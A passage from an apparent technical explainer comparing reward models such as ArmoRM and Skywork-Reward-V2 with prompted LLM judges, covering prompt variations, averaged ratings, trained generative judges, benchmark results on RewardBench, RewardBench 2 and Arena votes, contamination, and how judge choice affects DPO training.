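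When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the standard instructions, about 7 percentage points more than reruns alone would explain. The overall score again barely changed. In a separate comparison, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of outcomes but moved the score by only 0.2 points.

Asking for a label with no reasoning had the largest effect of any new instruction. With the standard criteria, it changed 41.6% of outcomes, mostly by turning wins into ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. In some of these ties, the judge may have picked the same position in both orders. The label-only judge was also more consistent, changing 5.6% of its outcomes on a rerun, but Yorke had no correct answers to check whether its verdicts were accurate.

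Outcomes were least stable when the answers were closely matched. Under the standard instructions, prompts that had tied in a separate run changed outcome 43% of the time, compared with about 5% for prompts with a clear winner. Only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome in all 17 runs.

### Adding criteria and averaging repeated runs

If a verdict is partly random, asking the judge several times and averaging its ratings should help. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this and three other methods that require no training. It used 1,753 RewardBench 2 questions and five judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each judge wrote a short explanation and rated each answer on its own, from 1 to 10. A judge got a question right only if it rated the correct answer higher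 than every other answer.

The averaging method takes the mean of k ratings of the same answer. If each rating has a standard deviation of σ and the calls are independent, then

standard deviation of the mean = σ / √k

The ratings for one answer typically had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, and averaging eight calls reduces this to about 0.1. Averaging also produces fractional scores, so two answers that both get an 8 on a single call might average 8.25 and 7.88 over eight.

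The second method adds one sentence to the instructions. The standard prompt lists the same general qualities for every question, including creativity and depth. For mathematics, Lail and Markham also told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. For safety, they told it to look for an appropriate refusal. The added criteria adapt the judgment to the type of question, roughly as ArmoRM's gate does by adjusting its weights. However, the benchmark supplied each question's category, which a developer without such labels would have to identify first.

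| Judge | One call | Eight calls | Eight calls with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | – |

Lail and Markham's main result is a gain of 13.5 percentage points, from 72.3% to 85.8%, but the two scores come from different models. Sonnet, the larger model, scored 72.3% with one call, and Haiku scored 85.8% with both methods. The best like-for-like figure for both methods on a large model is GPT-5.4's gain of 11.9 points. Most of that came from averaging, and three calls gave about two thirds of the averaging gain. Even at temperature zero, eight calls raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

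Much of the improvement came from breaking ties. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of questions with one call but only 4.5% with eight. Under Malik and colleagues' scoring, which gives partial credit for ties, the single-call baseline would have been higher and the gain probably much smaller. A developer who needs one winner would still benefit because, assuming nothing else changed, about 60% of the broken ties became correct answers.

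The criteria were less reliable. With one call, a one-sentence criterion raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in mathematics from 61.2% to 73.2%, but with eight calls, the same criterion lowered Sonnet's from 89.0% to 75.3%. There were only 183 mathematics questions, but a drop of nearly 14 points is hard to attribute to chance. Developers should therefore test a criterion on the model they plan to use, even if it sounds sensible.

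The other two methods added little. Showing the judge an example answer with its score helped by one or two points with one call and made almost no difference with eight. Lail and Markham also tried using GPT-5.4 mini first and bringing in GPT-5.4 when the smaller model's ratings varied. This did not beat the simpler methods at a similar cost, because varying ratings were only a weak sign of a mistake. Averaging also doesn't correct the ratings of a judge that is consistently wrong.

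Lail and Markham turned off the models' extended reasoning throughout. With it on, a single call might be more reliable and averaging might help less.

### Training the judge

Generative reward models add training on preference pairs to this procedure. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect of each step on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, tested on pairs from UltraFeedback with a majority vote over 32 samples. When prompted to give only a label, the model was right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Asking for reasoning first raised this to 68%, and training raised it to 74%, about the same as a Bradley-Terry reward model built from the same Llama model.

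To train the judge, Mahan and colleagues had it write several assessments of each pair of answers. They then used DPO, with an assessment that led to the recorded preference as the chosen text and one that didn't as the rejected text. Training only on the successful assessments left accuracy at 67%, so the judge evidently needed examples of bad reasoning as well.

In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark", while B names sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge assessed helpfulness, accuracy and other qualities, and repeatedly praised B as more comprehensive. The trained judge also described B as more detailed, but chose A because the user had asked for two species.

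RM-R1, a family of judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters, starts from more elaborate instructions (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, *RM-R1*). The judge first classifies the question as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning question, it solves the problem and checks both answers against its solution. For a chat question, it writes a rubric for that question, gives each item a weight and explains its choices. It then compares the answers and ends with "A" or "B".

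Chen and colleagues trained six versions. Three started from ordinary Qwen chat models and first learned to imitate about 8,700 written judgements from stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other three started from models that already had extensive training in reasoning, and skipped this stage. All six then went through reinforcement learning, with the judge itself as the policy:

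reward = 1 if the verdict matches the recorded preference, −1 otherwise

The reward depends only on the final letter, so this stage doesn't directly check whether the rubric is sensible or the solution is correct. Sun and colleagues addressed part of this in training their judge, S2J, which gets a reward of 0.5 for the right verdict and another 0.5 for a good solution of its own. When a question has no single correct answer, a conventional reward model scores that solution. Across four benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 66.9% without judge training, its RM-R1 version 71.3% and S2J 72.7%.

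RM-R1 is given instructions like a prompted judge and trained on preference data like a reward model, and it learned its style of reasoning from other language models. S2J's training also used a reward model that outputs only a number.

Unlike ArmoRM, RM-R1 picks a winner instead of giving each answer a score. Mahan and colleagues describe a way to turn such verdicts into scores for reinforcement learning. The judge compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer, and p is the probability that it prefers the new one. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives

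score of new answer − score of reference = log(p / (1 − p))

The probability p can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the labels "A" and "B", or from repeated votes. If the new answer wins 24 of 32 votes, p is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, about 1.1. ArmoRM computes its score in a single pass, while the voting method needs 32 written judgements.

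## Which judge picks the better answer more often?

Neither kind of judge wins on every test. ArmoRM beat GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on RewardBench, the benchmark its developers used, but GPT-4o did better on most of the tests that other researchers built later. By mid-2025, newer reward models no larger than ArmoRM were scoring higher than strong prompted judges such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench 2.

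Each of these tests is a fixed set of prompts with answers that have already been ranked. A judge's accuracy is the share of cases in which it picks the better answer, so guessing between two answers gives 50%. In some tests the ranking comes from people's votes, and in others it comes from a program that checks the answers, a language model's judgment, or mistakes that the researchers planted.

### RewardBench

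RewardBench, released in early 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. In many pairs, the right choice follows from how the researchers made them. Coding pairs contain a working program and one with a bug, and safety pairs test whether a judge prefers a refusal when the request is harmful and an answer when it is not. The chat pairs reuse answers from earlier benchmarks, and people checked the labels by hand. A "Chat Hard" category includes answers meant to mislead the judge.

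Wang and colleagues reported these results:

| Category | ArmoRM | GPT-4 Turbo | ArmoRM's backbone (Bradley-Terry) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 96.6 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 74.3 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.9 | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Prior sets | 74.3 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 72.6 |
| Overall | 89.0 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 83.3 |

The "prior sets" are pairs from older preference datasets, and they count half as much as the other categories:

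overall = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior sets) / 4.5

ArmoRM's 10.4-point advantage over GPT-4 Turbo in Reasoning therefore adds 10.4 / 4.5, or about 2.3 points, to its overall score, which is roughly half of its 4.7-point lead. Safety adds another 1.1 points, and the other categories add about half a point each. Reasoning also accounts for about half of ArmoRM's lead over GPT-4o.

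There are two reasons to doubt the Reasoning score. About 80,000 of the pairs used to train ArmoRM's gate came from PRM Phase 2, OpenAI's set of human-checked solutions to mathematics problems, and RewardBench's mathematics pairs come from the same project. The same questions may not appear in both, but the gate was trained on many similar pairs. RewardBench's developers also acknowledged that superficial features might reveal the right answer in the reasoning pairs, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out.

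Wang and colleagues concluded that ArmoRM could be a cheaper replacement for GPT-4 in many labelling jobs. That was a broad conclusion to draw from RewardBench, their only test.

### Votes from chatbot users

In October 2024, Frick and colleagues published a benchmark that uses no labels from language models. Part of it uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. This part has 16,038 votes from 6,120 people, comparing answers from 20 well-known models. All the models had already had some preference training, which Frick and colleagues expected to make their answers harder to tell apart.

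The table shows how often each judge agreed with the voters, leaving out votes for a tie. The prompted judges used the Arena-Hard instructions.

| Judge | Agreement with voters | Ranking of the 20 models (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 |
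| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 56.6% | 0.95 |

ArmoRM agreed with voters more often than a rule based only on length, but by less than one percentage point. No single judge reached 70% agreement, and even an ensemble of prompted judges reached only 68.6%. People often disagree about which of two good answers is better, so the highest possible agreement is probably well below 100%.

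The gap was widest on mathematics prompts, where GPT-4o agreed with voters 72.6% of the time and ArmoRM 59.3%. On RewardBench, ArmoRM had led GPT-4o by 12 points in the Reasoning category. The two results aren't directly comparable, since that category also contains code and voters may prefer a wrong answer. But they give little reason to think ArmoRM is generally better than GPT-4o at judging mathematics.

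The last column of the table shows how closely each judge's ranking of the 20 models matched the ranking from human votes. Frick and colleagues derived each judge's ranking from its verdicts and compared the two rankings using a Spearman correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. ArmoRM did well on this measure and the length rule did badly, although the two agreed with individual voters about equally often.

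This is possible because a ranking averages over many comparisons. Suppose that voters prefer model X to model Y in a share w of cases, and that the judge agrees with each vote with probability q, whichever model won. The judge then prefers X in this share of cases:

w × q + (1 − w) × (1 − q) = ½ + (2q − 1) × (w − ½)

If w is 60% and q is ArmoRM's 60.6%, the judge prefers X 52.1% of the time. X's measured lead is about a fifth of its real size, but it can still be detected with enough comparisons. Each model took part in about 1,600 comparisons.

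The length rule doesn't fit this assumption, because its mistakes favour whichever model writes more, and adding comparisons doesn't remove that bias. By contrast, the Skywork model has the lowest agreement of the judges in the table but one of the best rankings, so its many mistakes must have been spread fairly evenly over the models it judged. A developer could use such a judge to find out which of two chatbots is better, but it would be a poor choice for labelling individual pairs of answers.

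### Answers that a program can check

People don't always vote for the correct answer, so the other part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark uses questions from five public tests whose answers a program can check. Four language models wrote 32 answers to each question. Frick and colleagues dropped most questions on which nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong. They then drew five pairs of answers for each remaining question, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model.

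This design prevents a judge from succeeding by recognising which model wrote an answer. It also tests the judge on mistakes that a model made by itself, as it would during training.

| Judge | General knowledge | Mathematics | Graduate-level science | Code | Following instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
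| ArmoRM | 66% | 71% | 57% | 54% | 58% | 61% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% | 46% |

Claude's lead over ArmoRM comes from knowledge, mathematics and science. The two scored the same on code and instructions, and neither was much better than guessing on code.

Athene-RM-70B, a reward model, matched the best prompted judge, so ArmoRM's weaker result doesn't reflect a general limit of reward models. Athene-RM-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as ArmoRM, which explains part of the difference. An 8-billion-parameter version of Athene scored 62% on these pairs, hardly more than ArmoRM, but it agreed with Arena voters 64.6% of the time, four points more than ArmoRM did. Frick worked on both the benchmark and Athene, its best reward model, so the two are not fully independent.

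### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2 in June 2025 and revised it in 2026. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished messages that people sent to a chatbot, so a judge's developers are less likely to have trained on them.

For most prompts, the judge must pick the one correct answer out of four, so a guess is right 25% of the time. If a judge is right on 80% of pairs and its errors are independent, it would rank the correct answer above all three wrong ones 51% of the time (0.8³). A score of 66% on this test can therefore reflect a better judge than 66% on a test with pairs.

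The benchmark has six categories, each with its own source of right answers. The table compares an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with two prompted judges:

| Category (prompts) | What settles the right answer | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (475) | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agree | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions (160) | a program checks the constraint | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
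| Mathematics (183) | majority vote of models, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety (450) | GPT-4o with a rubric, then a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus (495) | wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties (102) | several answers are equally correct | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

A "precise instruction" is, for example, to answer without the letter u. In the Ties category, a prompt might ask for a colour of the rainbow. The judge should score red and green about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. The category's scoring therefore also compares the gap between the judge's scores for right and wrong answers with the spread of its scores for the right ones.

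Gemini leads by 12 points in mathematics, where it can work through the problem before judging. Skywork-Reward-V2 leads overall, mainly because of the Focus category. Without Focus, its average advantage over Gemini would fall from 4.6 points to 2.0. The wrong answers in Focus come from a language model that received a slightly different request, such as one about the effects of the atomic bombings when the user had asked about the arguments for and against them. Malik and colleagues checked this method but not each item. All categories count equally in the average, so small ones can have a large effect. The 4.4-point difference between Skywork-Reward-V2 and Gemini on precise instructions amounts to seven prompts.

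Several details of the set-up could help or hurt prompted judges. Language models supplied the labels for Factuality, which may favour judges that share their opinions, but safety filters may have blocked some of the requests in Safety. Malik and colleagues also tried only two ways of asking for a verdict, and Lail and Markham later showed, using averaged ratings, how much a different procedure can change the result.

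ArmoRM scored 66.5 on RewardBench 2 when Liu and colleagues tested it, slightly above two prompted judges from the same period, GPT-4o (64.9) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (64.7). An ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size, trained by Malik and colleagues, scored well above all three at 72.8. It lacks ArmoRM's named objectives and gate, but it was built on the newer Llama 3.1.

A reward model's score depends a lot on its starting model. With the same preference data, Malik and colleagues got a score of 64.9 from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 72.8 from the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 were better at mathematics, as Qwen itself is. The training data had narrower effects, with one public collection improving Safety and Focus and another improving Factuality. Combining the two collections gave the best average for every starting model.

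### ArmoRM and its rivals on seven tests

Liu and colleagues also ran several judges on a wider set of tests, which makes it possible to see whether an advantage on one test carries over to others. Three of these tests are new here:

- RMB covers 49 kinds of task. GPT-4 rated the answers and people checked the results.
- RM-Bench uses pairs that differ very little, sometimes by a few words that introduce an error, and varies the style of the answers separately.
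- JudgeBench pairs right and wrong answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Test | ArmoRM's backbone | ArmoRM | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.7 | 90.4 | 86.7 | 84.2 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9 | 66.5 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 84.1 |
| Arena votes | 63.1 | 60.6 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 77.3 |
| Frick and colleagues' correctness pairs | 61.1 | 60.6 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 83.4 |
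| RMB | 70.2 | 64.6 | 73.8 | 70.6 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 70.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 59.9 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| Average | 67.5 | 67.4 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 85.8 |

(The RewardBench figures are higher than those Wang and colleagues gave because they leave out the prior sets. The GPT-4o score may also come from a later version of the model.)

ArmoRM beats GPT-4o on the two RewardBench tests and loses on the other five, although the difference on JudgeBench is only 0.1 points. RMB may somewhat overstate GPT-4o's accuracy, since a closely related model rated the benchmark's answers. Such a bias can't explain the results on Arena votes or on answers checked by a program.

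The comparison with its own backbone reflects worse on ArmoRM. Adding the ratings and gate raised the backbone's score by 5.7 points on RewardBench and 3.6 on RewardBench 2, but lowered it on all five other tests, and the average hardly changed. Wang and colleagues' experiment with fixed weights, described earlier, showed that the gate helped on RewardBench, the only test they used, but this didn't make ArmoRM a better judge in general.

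Skywork-Reward-V2 is far ahead of the others. It is a standard Bradley-Terry model with a single score, so its advantage comes from its data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People verified a small part of the collection using search engines and language models. Prompted judges labelled more pairs after seeing similar examples that people had labelled. Reward models trained on these labels then helped filter the rest.

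The human labels were essential. In an early test, adding pairs that prompted judges had filtered on their own raised the average score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs filtered by people raised it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues also checked how often different labellers agreed with the verified human labels:

| Labeller | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judges alone | 75% | 63% |
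| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Prompted judges with human guidance and similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The verified labels came from people who could consult language models, which may inflate the result in the last row. Still, prompted judges clearly did better when given examples of the preferences they were supposed to apply. A reward model learns those preferences in training, whereas most of the tests in this section give the prompted judge only general instructions.

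Liu and colleagues tested their own models, but Malik and colleagues report the same score of 84.1 on RewardBench 2. Liu and colleagues also trained a Qwen3 model on the same pairs as their Llama model, and both have 8 billion parameters. The Qwen3 model averaged 79.3, compared with 85.8 for the Llama model, and agreed with Arena voters 70.6% of the time, compared with 77.3%. The best result therefore depends on something particular to the Llama version. The Qwen3 average is a safer guide to what to expect from this data, and it is still well above GPT-4o's average.

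### Contamination and tuning to the test

A judge can score highly because it is good or because its developers have fitted it to the test. The simplest form of such fitting is contamination, where test questions end up in the training data. Liu and colleagues removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a test prompt. They later searched for shorter runs in the answers as well, had a language model review the matches, and found no further contamination. This kind of search can miss reworded questions.

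Outsiders can't run the same check on GPT-4o or Claude, because their training data is secret. Frick and colleagues' correctness questions come from public benchmarks, so a prompted judge may have seen some of the answers in training. The Arena test is easier to keep out of training data, because researchers can collect new votes at any time. RewardBench 2 started with mostly unpublished prompts, but it loses this advantage as those prompts spread.

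Training data can also resemble a test without containing any of it. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model only on a public set of 100,000 Arena votes. It agreed with voters in the Arena test 69.4% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did, but its average over all seven tests was 61.7, one of the lower results among the datasets they tried. The model had learned what Arena voters like, which helps more with predicting their votes than with judging whether an answer is correct.

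Developers may also try many designs and publish the one with the best score, which can inflate its score even if no test questions leak. By 2025, there were signs of this on the original RewardBench. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that an increase on RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably come with better scores on newer tests. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a starting model or had very similar training data, so the 20 results did not represent 20 separate approaches.

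Malik and colleagues similarly found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench rose and fell together among reward models they had trained themselves, but less closely among other developers' models. They take the weaker correlation as a possible sign that those models were tuned to the first version. This is only moderate evidence, because the models they trained included some deliberately bad ones, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. But together with ArmoRM's uneven gains over its backbone, it is enough to make a RewardBench score a poor basis for choosing a judge.

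### Judges that reason before deciding

Most of the prompted judges so far were general chat models from 2024. Later models can reason at length before they answer, and on JudgeBench this made a large difference. Liu and colleagues list these scores:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |
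| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 81.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 78.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 59.8 |

OpenAI's o3-mini scored more than 11 points higher at high effort than at low effort, and the only difference was how long it reasoned. It did better than the reward model on reasoning and coding, where a judge can check an answer step by step. The reward model did better on knowledge questions, where thinking for longer helps less if the judge doesn't know the relevant facts. ArmoRM scored 59.7 overall, level with GPT-4o.

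Developers can also train a small model to reason about its verdicts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, describe a generative reward model that first lists the differences between two answers and marks which of them matter. It then turns the important ones into a rubric, assesses both answers on each point and chooses a winner. (This is a different team from the one behind RM-R1.) They compared it with older judges on two tests:

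| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGHTDIFF (8B) | generative reward model | 86.1 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 86.7 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | reward model | 90.4 | 67.7 | 79.1 |
| JudgeLRM (8B) | generative reward model | 82.2 | 74.4 | 78.3 |
| RM-R1 (7B, from Qwen 2.5) | generative reward model | 85.2 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompted judge | 84.2 | 61.0 | 72.6 |

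ArmoRM's average score looks competitive more than two years after its release, but its ranking differs sharply between benchmarks. Chen and colleagues included seven other generative reward models of about ArmoRM's size. ArmoRM beats all seven on RewardBench but loses to six of them on RM-Bench. It scored 97.3 in RewardBench's Reasoning category, but only 57.5 in mathematics and 53.1 in code on RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50. RM-Bench offers fewer clues to which answer is wrong besides the error itself, so ArmoRM probably relied on such clues in RewardBench.

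One of Chen and colleagues' experiments shows how training can produce this pattern. They rewarded a partly trained version of RIGHTDIFF only for picking the right winner. Its RewardBench score rose from 84.2 to 85.4, but its RM-Bench score fell from 73.5 to 71.8. When they also rewarded it for finding the differences that mattered, both scores rose, to 86.1 and 76.1.

Claude's scores show why numbers from different papers should be compared with caution. Both research teams report 84.2 for Claude on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench Chen and colleagues report 61.0 and Liu and colleagues report 74.5. The lower score would put Claude behind ArmoRM instead of ahead of it. GPT-4o's and ArmoRM's scores each differ by less than two points between the two papers. A different prompt or a different way of reading Claude's replies could explain the gap in Claude's scores.

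Chen and colleagues' paper appeared in November 2026, but all the prompted judges in its comparison date from 2024. The best evidence on newer judges is Lail and Markham's work with RewardBench 2 questions, described earlier. The four judges they tested with eight calls and added criteria scored between 81% and 86%. That is close to Skywork-Reward-V2's 84.1 and well above ArmoRM's 66.5, although the questions and scoring differed slightly.

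## Which judge is the better guide for training a model?

Neither kind of judge is always the better guide. When researchers trained copies of the same model on choices made by ArmoRM or by much larger language models, the copies trained on ArmoRM's choices often did as well or better. But a language model that graded answers against a separate checklist for each prompt was a better guide than ArmoRM on four of five benchmarks. The result also depends on how strongly the training optimizes for the judge's scores, because both kinds of judge have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit.

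A judge's accuracy on test pairs is only a rough guide to its value in training, partly because some mistakes do more damage than others. Suppose a judge labels pairs for DPO, is right with probability q, and makes its mistakes at random. At the start of training, a wrong label pushes the policy exactly as hard in the wrong direction as the correct label would have pushed it in the right one. Compared with perfect labels, the average push is therefore

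q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

If its errors are random, a judge that is right 80% of the time gives, on average, 60% of the training signal that a perfect judge would, and one that is right 60% of the time gives 20%. Both still move the model being trained in the right direction, and more data can make up much of the difference. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If a judge reliably prefers answers that sound confident, the model learns to sound confident, and more data reinforces this. Two judges can be equally accurate even if one makes random errors and the other makes errors that follow a pattern.

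The answers being judged also differ between testing and training. Test pairs often come from several models of unequal quality, while in training the judge usually compares answers from a single model. As training changes that model, it may start to write kinds of answers that no test included.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues directly tested how a reward model's accuracy relates to the results of training with it. They used each of nine reward models to select training data for the same language model, then asked people which of the resulting models they preferred.

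The experiment used 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from Chatbot Arena users, 500 from a general-knowledge test and 500 from a mathematics test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and nine reward models each scored all 128,000 answers. Each reward model's top-scoring answer was paired with a rejected answer from a randomly drawn place in its ranking, and the draw was the same for all nine. DPO on these pairs produced nine versions of Llama that differed only in which reward model had labelled their data.

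For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these versions with one another and with three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, and each model took part in about 2,000 comparisons. The scores below were calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula. A model that leads another by 100 points would win about 64% of the votes between them.

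| Model | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, unmodified | 1228 | 1218–1238 |
| Labels from Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Labels from Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| Labels from InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Labels from OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| **Labels from ArmoRM** | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified** | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
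| Labels from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Labels from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Labels from InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Labels from Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 |
| Llama 3 8B, unmodified | 1152 | 1143–1162 |

Training on ArmoRM's labels raised Llama's score by 11 points, enough to win about 52% of votes against the original. The two models' confidence intervals overlap, so the gain may be due to chance. The best labels raised the score by 38 points, enough to win about 55% of votes, and brought the 8-billion-parameter model close to the unmodified 70-billion-parameter one. Training on labels from four of the nine reward models lowered the score slightly, although these differences are also within the margin of error.

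Bigger reward models did not always give better results. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, came last. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model did clearly better than the 20-billion-parameter version, even though the larger model was more accurate on Frick and colleagues' pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

The best predictor of a reward model's value in training was how often it agreed with individual Arena votes. Athene-RM-70B agreed with voters more often than Athene-RM-8B, followed by ArmoRM and then the Gemma-based Skywork model, and the models trained on their labels finished in the same order. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots barely predicted its value in training. The Gemma-based Skywork model ranked them very well because its many mistakes averaged out, but DPO trains on individual pairs, so those mistakes still weaken its training signal. Among these reward models,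 higher RewardBench scores tended to go with worse trained models.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories, such as coding or hard prompts, predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did. They suggest that the model being trained can exploit any area where the reward model is weak, so strength elsewhere doesn't compensate.

Nine reward models is a small sample for conclusions of this kind. Agreement with Arena votes also had a built-in advantage as a predictor, because most of the training prompts and all of the final votes came from Chatbot Arena. The experiment included no prompted judge. A pairwise judge would have needed to give nearly a million verdicts to compare every pair of answers.

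### ArmoRM against a trained 70-billion-parameter judge

*Thinking LLMs* (2024), a paper from Meta and two American universities, compares ArmoRM with a judge that writes out its reasoning. The paper is mainly about Thought Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model to write private notes before it answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote eight outputs for each prompt, each with notes and an answer. The judge received only the answers. The outputs with the best and worst answers then became a pair for DPO, so the model could learn which notes led to good answers. The researchers ran up to four rounds, with 5,000 new prompts in each.

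The researchers compared ArmoRM with the Self-Taught Evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter generative reward model that reasons about two answers and picks one. It judged every pair among the eight answers in both orders, which takes 56 judgements per prompt. The researchers then turned the results into scores with an Elo formula, like those used to rate chess players. They also trained ordinary versions of Llama, without notes, in the same way.

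The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and compares the model's answers with them. Before training, Llama scored 24.9 without notes and 17.3 with them.

| Training | Judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | Self-Taught Evaluator | 34.8 | 40.3 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Without notes | ArmoRM | 35.3 | 43.2 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
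| With notes | Self-Taught Evaluator | 32.0 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 46.8 |
| With notes | ArmoRM | 33.8 | 44.1 | 49.8 | 51.1 |

ArmoRM led in every round, although it is almost nine times smaller. The gap was small after the first round, but by the fourth it had reached 5.5 points without notes and 4.3 points with them. ArmoRM also gave better results on Arena-Hard.

The two judges did not label identical answers throughout. Each policy wrote its own answers for the next round, so early differences could build up. The Self-Taught Evaluator also needed a stronger correction for length. The researchers rescaled the scores and lengths of the eight answers to a common scale and used

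corrected score = score − ρ × length

The ρ used was the smallest at which the chosen answers were, on average, no longer than the rejected ones. A larger ρ overrides more of the judge's verdicts, so ArmoRM may lead partly because its verdicts needed less correction.

### ArmoRM against prompted judges

The Self-Taught Evaluator had been trained to judge, so that contest doesn't settle how ArmoRM compares with a prompted judge. A better test comes from Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with DPO on the choices of two reward models and of a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, which they prompted in three ways:

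- The simple judge rated each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers sampled 25 ratings and took the average.
- The UltraFeedback judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 on that dataset's four qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, and the average was the score.
- The checklist judge rated each answer on a list of yes-or-no questions written for that prompt, such as whether a text is in Spanish.

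To write the checklists, the 72-billion-parameter model used answers of varying quality to list the ways an answer to the prompt could fail. It also gave each checklist question a weight from 0 to 100. It then rated each answer 25 times on every question. When a program could check a requirement exactly, such as the presence of a keyword, the program's result counted as much as the model's average rating. The final score was the weighted average over the checklist.

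The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and the policy wrote two answers to each. For each judge, the researchers kept the 40% of pairs on which its scores differed most. For checklists, they measured this by the largest difference on any single question.

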